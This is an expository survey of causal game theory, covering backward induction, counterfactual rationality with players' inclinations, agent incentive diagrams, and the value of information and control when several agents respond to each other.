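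Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that such doubts can't arise if it is common knowledge that each player would act rationally at every one of their moves, including those they know they will never reach. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Stalnaker proved that the same assumption does not imply backward induction.

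Halpern shows in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that both theorems are correct, using a single model that covers both. He traces the conflict to the phrase "if the player were to reach this move". On Aumann's reading, Bob has the same beliefs about the rest of the game at move 2 as he had at the start, while Stalnaker lets Bob revise them. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), Stalnaker holds that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how the player would respond to surprising information. He also objects to models that treat belief as knowledge, as Aumann's do, because players in them never have a false belief to revise.

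How a player should respond to a surprising move depends on whether it is a sign of more to come. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, find that players need to know that the others will be rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob can conclude that Alice blundered at move 1 and still stop at move 2 if he is sure that she won't blunder again. Such confidence is plausible if her hand slipped, but much less so if she continued on purpose.

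Aumann's 1998 paper avoids the issue for the centipede game by assuming only common knowledge that players are rational at the moves they actually reach. Suppose the game could get as far as move 3 and no further. Bob would know at move 2 that Alice was about to stop, which would leave him with 3 when he could have had 4, so he would have stopped first. The same argument works for any later end point and for move 2 itself, so Alice must stop at once. The argument doesn't establish what Bob would have done if she had continued. He may have planned to continue too, as long as Alice didn't know it. In other games, this weaker assumption does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome.

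An example in Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, shows that two reasonable ways of thinking can agree about what happens and disagree about what would have happened. Alice can take 3, leaving Bob with 0, or enter a second stage where both choose at the same time:

| Alice, Bob | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

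If we consider the second stage by itself, Bob never plays right, so Alice plays top, and Bob therefore plays left. Entering is worth 2 to Alice, so she takes the 3 instead. But suppose Bob sees her enter. She has given up 3, and top would give her at most 2, so he may conclude that she is hoping for the 4 and will play bottom. In that case he should play middle. Alice takes the 3 whether she expects Bob to play left or middle.

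Bonanno asks why a theory of rational play should have to say what Bob would do, since he never has to choose. A theory that only predicts behaviour can leave the question open. But if an outsider intervenes by secretly making Alice enter, the result depends on whether Bob plays left or middle. The secret university mandate raised the same problem in the job market.

### What a causal game assumes

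Best responses in a causal game are defined under Aumann's assumption. A worker who considers skipping university takes the firm's hiring rule as given, but knows that the firm will see this choice and may act differently, because there is an arrow from education to hiring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither decision has an arrow into the other, so Alice's action can't affect Bob's. Players also know the game's tables, so modelling a player who is wrong about the effects of her own choice requires the nested beliefs described earlier.

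A worker who is only considering a different decision rule assumes that the firm's rule would stay the same. The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's is consistent with this, because it represents changes that the firm knows about, such as a public commitment.

We can represent real detection by adding a variable for what the other player observes. In the earlier game, a leader chose top or bottom, a follower chose left or right, and the leader always played top. Now let the follower see the leader's move with probability p, and suppose the follower plays left after seeing top and right otherwise. Bottom gives the leader 3 and top gives 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p, so playing bottom is an equilibrium if p is at least 1/2.

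The same device fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob may see Alice's choice, he still earns 1 more by defecting whatever he has seen, so Alice loses nothing by defecting too. In Halpern and Pass's account, Bob cooperates because he thinks Alice might notice if he changed his mind. Adding both leaks to the graph would create a loop between the two decisions, which a causal game doesn't allow. We could split each decision into an intention, a leak and a revised intention, but Halpern and Pass note that such a sequence has no natural end, and that the meaning of "intending" is unclear if players can always revise. If we end the sequence with a final choice that nobody sees, both players defect there.

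We could instead write Alice's belief into her rationality relation, so that it allows cooperation whenever pβ ≥ 1/2. If Bob's relation is the same and p ≥ 1/2, mutual cooperation becomes a rational outcome. But if somebody then secretly made Alice defect, the model would predict that Bob certainly cooperates, because no arrow connects her decision to his. The model would therefore represent players who wrongly think their intentions are visible.

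Modeling how players react to surprising moves also requires an added variable. Subgame perfection gives the backward-induction answer in the centipede game because Bob keeps the same view of Alice's later decision rule whatever she does at move 1. To let him learn from her move, we can add a chance variable for her character that only she observes. Suppose that with probability t < 1/3 she is a person who always continues, and otherwise she has the payoffs in the table.

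In equilibrium, an ordinary Alice can't always stop at move 1. If she did, Bob would assume that anyone who continued was the unusual type and would continue too, so she would gain by continuing. She can't always continue either, because Bob would then learn nothing from her move and would stop. Instead, she continues with probability 2t/(1 − t). Bob then believes that a third of those who continue are the unusual type, and he continues with probability 1/3. If t is 0.1, the game gets past move 1 in 30% of cases.

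As t approaches 0, Alice almost always stops at once, as backward induction predicts. But Bob's probability of continuing stays at 1/3 for every positive t. If somebody secretly made an ordinary Alice continue at move 1, she would get 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 on average, while the model without the added variable predicts 1.

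## Players who use their own inclinations as evidence

In a causal game, the levels of Pearl's hierarchy describe the questions an observer can ask. *Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same levels to describe how players choose. It starts from the idea that a player's first inclination can be evidence about a factor the player can't observe, when that factor influences both the inclination and the payoffs.

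One of the paper's examples is a casino with two slot machines. A gambler's inclination towards one machine or the other depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, and the casino sets its payouts using the same two facts. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. (The paper gives 10%, but its payout table implies 15%.) Those who choose regardless of inclination win 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum, and those who play the machine they are not drawn to win 45%. An inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random finds that both machines pay out 30% of the time, and so detects no violation.

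### Three ways of choosing

Write X′ for the action a player is inclined to take and X for the action it actually takes. A player can act at three levels:

- Level 1: follow the inclination, so that X = X′.
- Level 2: ignore the inclination and choose an action, perhaps at random.
- Level 3: choose an action in the light of the inclination, using a rule h, so that X = h(X′).

Level 3 includes the other two, since h can return the inclination itself or always return the same action. With two actions there are four deterministic rules: follow, always take the first action, always take the second, and reverse. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, a rule's expected payoff is

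Σ P(X′ = x′) · E[payoff | X′ = x′, do(X = h(x′))]

where the sum runs over the possible inclinations x′. Whenever h(x′) differs from x′, the term is counterfactual, because it concerns players who were about to do one thing and did another. Experimenters can still measure it. They interrupt a player just before it acts, record what it was about to do, and then pick its action at random.

If a player changes its mind several times, Maiti and colleagues count only the last choice before the interruption as its inclination. But a player who knows it will reverse its last choice may start to choose differently. The model assumes this doesn't happen, and that inclinations keep depending on the hidden factor in the same way.

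### A Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden circumstances

In the paper's main example, each of two prisoners is independently in favourable circumstances with probability 0.4 and adverse ones with probability 0.6. These circumstances, such as the competence of the prisoner's lawyer, affect both inclinations and sentences, but neither prisoner can observe them.

In the first version of the example, the prisoners read their circumstances correctly, and feel inclined to cooperate when the circumstances are favourable and to defect when they are adverse. In the second version, the prisoners misread their circumstances, so their inclinations are reversed.

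Prisoners who ignore their inclinations face the same Prisoner's Dilemma in both versions. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −1.9 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets −0.5 and the other gets −7. In the standard equilibrium, both therefore defect.

Here are a prisoner's expected payoffs in the second version, where inclinations are misleading:

| Own rule | Other follows | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other reverses |
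|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| Cooperate | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| Defect | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Reverse | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Defecting is better than following or cooperating in every column, so neither prisoner follows or cooperates. Against the two rules that remain, reversing gives 0, while defecting gives −1.9 or −2.4. In the only equilibrium, both prisoners reverse their inclinations and get 0.

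The gain therefore remains when both prisoners use their inclinations as evidence. But if one starts reversing while the other still defects, the reversing prisoner's payoff rises from −1.9 to 0 and the defecting prisoner's falls to −2.4.

In the first version, "follow" and "reverse" are swapped, so the prisoners should follow their inclinations. A trial that assigns actions at random can't distinguish the two versions.

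A rule against acting on instinct may help or harm people, depending on how reliable their instincts are. Maiti and colleagues imagine a police officer facing an armed suspect, who is a criminal with probability 0.1. Only criminals will shoot. The officer gets −2 for failing to shoot a criminal, −1 for shooting a civilian and 0 otherwise. Under a law against shooting, the officer's expected payoff is −0.2. Without the law, well-trained officers, whose instincts are right 90% of the time, would get −0.11 by following them. Officers whose instincts are right only 10% of the time would get −0.99 by following them, though they could get −0.11 by doing the opposite.

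Players can learn such payoffs even if they never see each other's inclinations. Suppose both prisoners note their own inclinations and then act at random. Each prisoner finds that, for a given inclination of their own and a given pair of actions, one outcome occurs about 60% of the time and another about 40%. These frequencies match how often the other prisoner has each of two inclinations. If the payoffs are noisy, the method has to separate overlapping distributions, which requires further assumptions. The method doesn't always reveal which inclination is which, but relabelling them leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. In a simulation with 100,000 samples, the estimated payoffs were close to the true ones.

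### When the extra option backfires

In another of the paper's games, the ability to use inclinations makes both players worse off. Each player is equally likely to be inclined towards either of two actions. The payoffs depend only on whether each player follows or reverses its inclination:

| Player 1, player 2 | Player 2 follows | Player 2 reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 follows | −2, 2 | −2, −6 |
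| Player 1 reverses | 2, −2 | −4, 0 |

A player who ignores its inclination happens to follow it half the time. If neither player can deliberately reverse its inclination, player 1 ignores its own, player 2 follows its own, and both get 0. If player 1 can reverse its inclination, it does so, because it then gets 2 instead of 0 when player 2 follows its inclination, and −1 instead of −1.5 when player 2 ignores it. Player 2 then does better by ignoring its inclination, and both get −1.

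Maiti and colleagues don't allow player 2 to reverse in this game. If they did, both players would randomize in the only equilibrium, with player 1 following with probability 1/5 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Player 1 would get −2 and player 2 would get −1.2. If both ignored their inclinations, each would get −1.5.

To deal with this, Maiti and colleagues add an earlier stage, the "layer selection game". Each player chooses whether to keep only level 1, only level 2, both, or all of level 3. The payoffs for each combination of choices are those of a Nash equilibrium in the game restricted to those options. We find an equilibrium of this first stage, let the players keep every option they might have chosen there, and solve the resulting game. The solution is called a causal Nash equilibrium, which is unrelated to the concept of the same name in Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues.

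In the example, player 1 can give up level 3, and then both get 0. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 keeps level 3, player 2 keeps only level 2, and both get −1. Giving up an option is a form of commitment, and Maiti and colleagues assume this commitment is common knowledge. They also have to assume that player 1 can't go back on its choice, because once player 2 was following, player 1 would get 2 by reversing.

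A causal Nash equilibrium always exists, because both stages are finite games. A second theorem shows that when players don't randomise over levels in the first stage, no player can gain by switching levels on its own. This follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these strategies "dominate" those of standard game theory, and the 2026 conference version, *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, repeats it. But the theorem doesn't compare a causal Nash equilibrium with a standard one, and the causal one can be worse for every player.

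Suppose two fishing crews each choose between two bays, and each has a hunch, which is always right, about which bay holds its fish. If only one crew finds fish, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both find fish, they deplete the stock and get 1 each. If both miss, the stock recovers and they get 3 each. If both crews ignore their hunches, each finds fish half the time and gets 2 on average. But each crew does better by following its hunch, whatever the other does. It gets 2.5 instead of 2 if the other ignores its hunch, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the other follows it. So both crews follow their hunches and get 1 each.

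How much inclinations are worth can't be read off an ordinary payoff table. For any ordinary game, one can construct two games that match it when players ignore their inclinations, but in which following them is better than the standard equilibrium in one and worse in the other. The trick is to add a term to a player's payoff:

α · (1 if the action matches the inclination, otherwise 0) − α · q(a)

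Here a is the action taken, and q(a) is the probability of being inclined towards it. A player who ignores its inclination matches it with probability q(a), so the term averages zero. A player who follows its inclination always matches it, so the term's average has the same sign as α. The proof in *Counterfactual Rationality* uses a slightly different term, which averages zero only if the player is equally likely to be inclined towards each action. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the version above.

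### Repeated interaction

*Sequential Causal Games* extends the framework to players who act several times and may see earlier moves. Thumm (2025) had already worked on such an extension in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, with less encouraging results. In Maiti and Bareinboim's version, a policy bases each action on what the player has observed and is inclined to do. A best response of this kind is at least as good as one that ignores inclinations, because the player can still ignore them.

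They tested the idea in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. A player's body language gave the opponent a hunch about the player's card, and the hunch was right 80% of the time. Players who used these hunches won money from players who followed the standard equilibrium strategy. This is unsurprising, because that strategy is an equilibrium of a game in which nobody gives away their cards. Using the hunches would also be the right strategy under a standard analysis that included body language among the things players observe.

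In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim study how players can learn such policies. A Markov game passes through a series of states, and the players' actions affect their rewards and the next state. In a causal Markov game, each player also has a hidden factor at every stage that influences that player's inclination and can affect everybody's rewards and the next state. These factors are independent across players and stages.

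In this paper's simpler definition of a causal Nash equilibrium, every player has access to all the level 3 policies, and none can gain by switching to another. Without the first stage, players can't give up an option that hurts them. In the game where reversing backfires, they would get −2 and −1.2 if both could reverse.

The first of two main algorithms assumes that players learn each other's inclinations after every move. It estimates the rewards and the chances of moving between states, then works backwards from the last stage. With high probability, it finds a policy profile from which no player can gain more than ε after a number of episodes on the order of

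H⁴ · S² · A³ / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of stages, S the number of states, and A the number of possible combinations of the players' actions. The corresponding bound for ordinary Markov games has A in place of A³, so with two players and two actions each, the new bound is 16 times as large.

The second algorithm is for two players who never learn each other's inclinations. They first act at random and separate the mixed outcomes, much as the prisoners do. With more data, their policies approach an equilibrium, but there is no bound on the amount needed. Each player's inclinations must also affect the rewards in distinguishable ways, and both players must cooperate by acting at random during the learning phase.

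Maiti and Bareinboim tried the second algorithm in a repeated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where inclinations are reliable. After 100,000 rounds of learning, the player faced two fixed opponents for 10,000 rounds each, one who always defected and one who copied the player's last move. The player stayed near 0, while the opponents lost about 23,000 and 35,000 respectively. Neither opponent used its own inclinations, so these results show how well the policy exploits such players but not how well it does against another learner.

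They also added inclinations to a method for training neural networks and tested it in two simulated navigation tasks. Gusts of wind pushed the targets around and blinded the agents' sensors. During a gust, the "causal" agents received a signal pointing towards their target:

| Task | Reward per agent with the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three targets | −24.00 | −31.93 |
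| Two agents approach a target and keep an adversary away | 26.88 | 5.86 |

The experiment gives little support to the theory. The signal was computed from the true positions of the targets, so the agents that received it had better information than those that didn't. In the first task, the causal agents were also ahead by 7.06 in episodes without wind, when the signal was blank, so most of their advantage of 7.93 didn't come from using the signal in the test. Each result comes from a single training run. In an earlier experiment on the second task with a different learning algorithm, the adversary learned to exploit the causal agents' predictable behaviour, and the agents without the signal did better.

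### Do causal games leave out hidden common causes?

*Sequential Causal Games* objects that the arrows in multi-agent influence diagrams stand for statistical dependence or information, and that these diagrams can't represent hidden common causes. The first objection is fair for Koller and Milch's diagrams but not for causal games, whose arrows stand for causes.

*Counterfactual Rationality* directly criticises causal games, pointing out that a decision in a causal game has no probabilities until the agent picks a policy, so the game doesn't specify what players are naturally inclined to do. It also objects to the assumption that the exogenous variables are independent. It concludes that both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma correspond to the same structural causal game, although the prisoners should follow their inclinations in one and reverse them in the other.

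This is true if the diagram contains only the decisions and the payoffs. But the assumption of independent noise rules out only common causes that are missing from the diagram, and a modeller can include variables that no player observes. For each prisoner, we add a node for the circumstances and a node for the inclination. Arrows run from the circumstances to the inclination and to both prisoners' payoffs. Another arrow runs from the inclination to the decision. No arrow runs from the circumstances to the decision, so the prisoner doesn't observe the circumstances.

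The two versions are now different causal games, because the inclinations have different probability tables. Each prisoner has the same four deterministic rules as before, and the only equilibrium of the second version is again for both to reverse.

Maiti and colleagues anticipate a simpler repair, in which a causal game gives each decision a default function of the hidden factors. They object that an agent must be able to observe these factors to use them as inputs. But the prisoner in our diagram observes only an inclination, as players do in their model. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* solves each stage as a Bayesian game, a standard model of players with private information, and treats the inclination as that information.

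A prisoner's circumstances, such as the quality of their lawyer, need their own node. An arrow straight from inclination to payoff would give the right equilibria, but it would wrongly imply that persuading the prisoner to feel like defecting changes those circumstances.

Modelling inclinations separately helps when we don't know what the hidden factor is. To draw the causal game, we have to name the factor and give its probabilities, but an experimenter who records inclinations before assigning actions can estimate the payoffs without identifying it. Maiti and colleagues' framework also represents how players behave by instinct. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who each cooperate by instinct 90% of the time get about −1.5, which is better than −1.9. We can calculate this with a causal game once we supply the policy, but nothing in the game marks that policy as instinctive.

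Causal games are also more flexible about shared influences on inclinations. If both prisoners have the same incompetent lawyer, a causal game can include one node for the lawyer with arrows into both inclinations. The one-move framework allows this too, but causal Markov games require the hidden factors to be independent across players, so the only shared influence on inclinations is the state, which everybody observes.

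The framework of Hammond and colleagues also distinguishes changes that players know about from changes they don't, a distinction Maiti and colleagues don't make. Suppose the prisoners in the second version take a course that teaches them to read their circumstances correctly. If they know it has worked, they start following their inclinations and still get 0. If they don't, they keep reversing inclinations that are now reliable, and each gets −2.4.

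## The value of information and control when others respond

In one of Maiti and colleagues' games, each player loses 1 because player 1 can reverse its inclination. An agent on its own can't lose this way. It can ignore information and leave options unused, so having more of either never lowers the best payoff it can expect. This argument fails when other agents are present, because they may change their policies once they know what the agent can see or do.

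### Four notions for a single agent

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies an agent that makes one decision. In one example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which school applicants attended, the school affects their education, and their education determines their grade. The system's inputs are each applicant's school and gender, though gender has no effect on grades. Its payoff is the accuracy of its prediction. We can give the system something to influence by adding that the university tells students their predicted grades, which affects their motivation and therefore their real grades.

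Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable can have:

- Value of information: the agent's best expected payoff is higher if it sees the variable before deciding.
- Value of control: its best expected payoff would be higher if it could also choose how the variable is determined.
- Response incentive: under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision.
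- Instrumental control incentive: the decision affects the agent's payoff by way of the variable. More exactly, the expected payoff would change if the variable took the value that some other decision would have given it, while the decision itself stayed the same.

We can test for each property using only the graph. The tests use the idea of a useless observation. An observation is useless if, when we hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes, no open path connects it to a payoff the decision can affect. Gender is useless here, so we delete its arrow into the prediction.

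| Property | What the graph must contain | Variables that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The variable would not be useless if the agent observed it | School, education |
| Response incentive | A chain of arrows from the variable to the decision, after deletion | Race, school |
| Value of control | A chain of arrows from the variable to the payoff, after deletion | Race, school, education, motivation, grade |
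| Instrumental control incentive | A chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the payoff | Motivation, grade |

The first test doesn't apply to motivation and grades, because the prediction affects them and the system can't observe them beforehand.

Race shows why the first two properties differ. A system that knows the school learns nothing more about grades from race, so race has no value of information. But race affects the school, so the best predictions still depend on race. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy is "counterfactually unfair", meaning that some applicants would have received a different prediction had their race been different. Hiding the school from the system removes this incentive, but race then gains value of information, so a system that got access to race would use it.

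The last two properties differ because agents can't influence everything they would like to control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) quotes a description of value of control as the most one should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to set a variable. The system would benefit if such a wizard made everyone's education uniform, but its prediction comes too late to affect education. Incentives are meant for predicting behaviour, so they should apply only to variables the agent can influence.

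Designers can use the tests to remove an incentive. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original tastes. No chain of arrows then runs from the system's choice of posts through users' changed opinions to its payoff. This works only if the model's predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts on opinions.

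All four tests are complete, so if a variable passes one, some choice of the game's parameters gives it the corresponding property. For value of information, consider an agent that gets 1 for calling a fair coin correctly. Seeing the coin raises its best expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. Some variables are useful only in combination with another. Suppose the agent must guess a secret bit and sees a coded message, which equals the bit if a fair coin landed heads and its opposite if the coin landed tails. Neither the coin nor the message gives any information about the bit by itself, but together they reveal it. The coin therefore has value of information for an agent that sees the message.

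### A used car

Suppose a used car has quality 0 or 2 with equal probability. The seller values the car at its quality, and the buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. The price is 1.25. The buyer accepts or rejects the price, and if the buyer accepts, the seller decides whether to sell.

If neither side knows the quality, the car is worth an average of 1 to the seller and 1.5 to the buyer. They agree to the sale, so the seller gets 1.25 and the buyer gains 0.25.

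Now suppose the seller secretly learns the quality. The buyer still says yes. The seller sells a bad car for 1.25 and keeps a good one, which gives an expected payoff of

½ × 1.25 + ½ × 2 = 1.625

If the buyer knows that the seller has had the car inspected, the buyer realises that the seller will sell it only if it is bad. Saying yes would mean paying 1.25 for a worthless car half the time, so the buyer says no and the seller keeps a car worth 1 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.375 to the seller if the inspection is secret, but −0.25 if the buyer knows about it.

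Changing the price wouldn't lead to a sale. An informed seller wants at least 2 for a good car, but cars are worth only 1.5 to the buyer on average. At any price below 2, only worthless cars are for sale. Economists call this a market for lemons.

The buyer can lose by learning the quality too. Here are the payoffs for the seller and the buyer in each case:

| Who learns the quality | Other side doesn't know this | Other side knows this |
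|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1.25, 0.25 |
| Seller | 1.625, −0.625 | 1, 0 |
| Buyer | 0.625, 0.875 | 1, 0 |

If the buyer secretly knows the car's quality, they say yes only to a good car, and the unsuspecting seller sells it. But if the seller knows that the buyer is informed, the seller takes a yes as proof that the car is good and keeps it.

In a causal game, letting the seller learn the quality means adding an arrow from quality to the seller's decision. If both sides know about the arrow when they choose their policies, the seller gets 1. If neither knows, the seller has no plan for using the information and still gets 1.25. The seller gets 1.625 only with an intervention that the buyer doesn't see, of the kind Mishra and colleagues introduced, where the buyer's policy is fixed at yes before we add the arrow and the seller knows about it.

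### When information cannot hurt

Hammond and colleagues point out that the value of information can be negative when other agents know about it. If the information stays secret and the agent is right about the others' policies, its value can't be negative, because those policies stay fixed, like the probability tables in a one-player game, and the agent can ignore what it learns.

Information also can't hurt a player in strictly competitive two-player games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same expected total. In equilibrium, each player gets exactly the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Learning something can't reduce that guarantee, because the player could still follow its old policy. The car game is different because a sale creates an average value of 1/2, and the seller's information prevents the sale.

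Even in a strictly competitive game, the size of the benefit depends on what the other player knows. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, gives the example of two firms that set prices for a new product. The leader chooses a high or low price first, and the follower sees it before choosing. The market is good or bad with equal probability. The two firms' payoffs add up to 9 in a good market and 6 in a bad one, and the leader's share is as follows:

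| Leader's price, follower's price | Bad market | Good market |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 5 | 5 |
| Low, high | 1 | 6 |
| High, low | 3 | 4 |
| High, high | 2 | 7 |

If neither firm knows the market, the follower does best by choosing the opposite of the leader's price, and the leader gets 3.5 whichever price it sets. Suppose the leader can buy a study that reveals the state of the market. Its value depends on what the follower knows:

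| What the follower knows | Leader's expected payoff | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the study | 4.5 | 1 |
| That the leader has the study, but not its result | 89/22, or about 4.05 | 6/11 |
| The result too | 3.5 | 0 |

Ponssard analyses the middle case. If the leader always chose a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, the follower could infer the market from the price, and the study would be worth nothing. In equilibrium, the leader therefore hides part of what it knows. It sets a low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one. The follower then believes the market is good with probability 4/5 after a low price, and bad with probability 3/4 after a high price. With these beliefs, the follower is indifferent between its two prices.

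Ponssard describes the leader's price as a second experiment on the market, which the follower observes. He returned to the subject in *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* (1976). Ponssard (1979) studied a market with more firms in *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function in an Oligopolistic Market* and found that information loses value sharply as more of them share it. Firms that split the cost of a survey may therefore lose more than they save.

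Outside strictly competitive games, information can still be useful to an agent when others know the agent has it. Suppose the firm in the job market could test workers' temperament. It would hire the hard-working and reject the lazy, raising its expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/2, whether or not workers knew about the test. Workers who knew would stop studying, but this wouldn't affect the firm.

### The option to change something

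The ability to control a variable can make an agent worse off for the same reason. Suppose neither side knows the car's quality, but the seller can remove some parts after the buyer agrees to the sale. The parts are worth 0.3 to the seller, and removing them halves the car's value to the buyer. If the buyer doesn't suspect this, the seller gets 1.25 + 0.3 = 1.55. But if the buyer knows the seller can do this, the buyer expects a car worth 0.75 and refuses to pay 1.25, so the seller keeps the car and gets 1. The value of control is 0.3 in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

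The seller can restore the sale by giving up the option, for example by leaving the car with a garage that the buyer trusts. Like the commitments discussed earlier, this works only if the buyer knows about it.

The single-agent test would treat the buyer's decision as a fixed probability table. By that test, control of the car's state could be valuable to the seller, because a chain of arrows leads from that state to the seller's payoff. This is correct if the buyer doesn't know the seller has this option, but a buyer who knows about it will also decide differently, which changes the probabilities in the table.

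The test for instrumental control incentives can miss the influence that an agent's policy has on other agents' decisions. The seller acts after the buyer, so no chain of arrows runs from the seller's decision to the buyer's, and the seller has no incentive to influence the buyer's answer according to the test. But the buyer's answer depends on what the buyer expects the seller to do, so the seller can influence it by visibly adopting a different policy. In the mechanised game, this influence runs from the seller's decision rule to the buyer's. A definition for several agents has to state whether it covers only the effects of an agent's actions or also the effects of its policy on what others do.

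### What a definition for several agents must specify

The definition must first state which agents know about the new information or control, since this alone changed the seller's result from a gain to a loss. Next, it must state which equilibria we compare. Let π be an equilibrium without the information and π′ one with it. The value of the information to agent i is then a set of differences,

E[payoff of i with the information, under π′] − E[payoff of i without it, under π]

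with one for each pair of equilibria that we allow.

The car game without information has a second Nash equilibrium. The buyer says no, and the seller plans to refuse if the buyer says yes. Neither can gain by switching alone. Adding information then has these effects on the seller:

| Equilibrium without information | Seller's payoff | Change if the seller learns in secret | Change if the buyer knows |
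|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 1.25 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| No sale | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subgame perfection removes the second equilibrium, because a seller who doesn't know the quality should accept 1.25 for a car worth 1 on average. The value to the seller is then +0.375 for secret information and −0.25 for known information. Without this refinement, we can say only that secret information never hurts the seller and that known information never helps.

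As with the raise in the coordination game, each old equilibrium leads to its own new outcome only if the information is secret. If everyone knows about it, we could compare the best new equilibrium with the best old one, the worst with the worst, or the worst new one with the best old one, as in the target that Mishra and colleagues set for employment. These comparisons can give different answers about whether information helps.

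A definition must also state whether an incentive must exist in some equilibria or in all of them. Hammond and colleagues raise this question without settling it. In the job market example, the firm's hiring responds to temperament in equilibria where only some workers study, because making a lazy worker hard-working might lead them to get a degree, and the firm might hire them only if they have one. In equilibria where nobody studies or everybody does, changing a worker's temperament changes neither their education nor the firm's decision.

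Even in the equilibrium where some workers study, the firm has no response incentive under the single-agent definition, which requires every optimal policy to respond. If we hold the workers' policy fixed, the firm could hire everyone and still get 1/2. But hard workers would then stop studying, so this would no longer be an equilibrium. The definition could therefore require either that all of the firm's best policies respond, given the workers' fixed policy, or only that its equilibrium policy does. The firm meets only the second requirement here.

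### Four reasons to care about a decision

A related question does have a graphical answer for several agents. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, ask when an agent has any reason to care which action it takes. They find four patterns, which Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, explain informally. The car and job market games can illustrate them:

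| Pattern | How the decision matters to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | It affects the agent's payoff without passing through another agent's decision | The seller keeps or sells the car |
| Manipulation | It changes another agent's payoff, so that the other does what the agent wants | The seller offers a refund if the car is bad |
| Signalling | It conveys something the agent knows and the other would like to know | A hard-working worker gets a degree |
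| Revealing or denying | It determines how much another agent can find out | The seller allows or refuses an inspection |

A decision can fit several patterns. For example, getting a degree is a signal, but it also has a direct effect because studying takes effort. In the last pattern, the agent doesn't need to have the information. A seller who doesn't know the car's quality can still let the buyer's mechanic inspect it.

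Pfeffer and Gal prove that if an agent cares about a decision, at least one pattern is present. Conversely, if a pattern is present, the agent cares about the decision for some choice of the game's numbers. The first result assumes "well-distinguishing" strategies, in which agents never base their actions on information irrelevant to their decision.

This assumption can exclude useful behaviour. Suppose an adviser sees which of two doors hides a prize and points to one, and a contestant then chooses a door. The adviser's salary is fixed, so pointing to the right door is consistent with equilibrium, and a contestant who expects this always wins. But the prize's location is irrelevant to the adviser's payoff, so the adviser's strategy is not well-distinguishing. If we exclude it, the contestant wins only half the time.

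Antos and Pfeffer use the patterns to simplify games. Their algorithm replaces each decision that fits none of the four patterns with a random choice and deletes the arrows into it. It then removes observations that have become useless and repeats the process, since each deletion may leave another decision that fits none of the patterns. The order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the smaller game can be exponentially faster to solve. Every equilibrium of the smaller game corresponds to one of the original game, but some of the original equilibria may be lost, such as the one in which the adviser helps the contestant.

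The patterns could also help people understand a recommended strategy. Antos and Pfeffer suggest that a computer could explain that an action will encourage another agent to help, rather than only that the action is part of an equilibrium. In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, they propose using the patterns in games where players have private information, including those without a common prior.

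But the patterns don't determine the value of information. In the car game, the seller acts last, so the seller's decision has only a direct effect, with or without an inspection. The inspection causes a loss because the buyer foresees how the seller will use the result, and none of the four patterns describes this.

### Tests for several decisions

The tests are also more complicated when an agent makes several decisions, even if it is the only agent. Suppose a manager reads a report today and writes a note to use in tomorrow's decision, but will still have the report tomorrow. The note is useless, so we can delete its arrow into tomorrow's decision. What the manager writes then doesn't matter, so we can also delete the report's arrow into today's decision. We couldn't have deleted that arrow first, because the note still seemed useful.

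Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed repeating such deletions until no useless arrows remain, and proved that this never removes a valuable observation. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved that the method is also complete for chance variables, provided the agent has sufficient recall.

The method is not complete for an agent's memory of its own decisions. In an earlier example, a person chose left or right twice and got 2 for choosing left both times. The arrow from the first choice to the second remains after the deletions, but remembering the first choice has no value because the person can plan to choose left both times.

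A complete test is harder to find without sufficient recall. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, studied a proposed test for this case. They proved that some of its conditions for ruling out useful information are necessary, but did not settle whether the others are.

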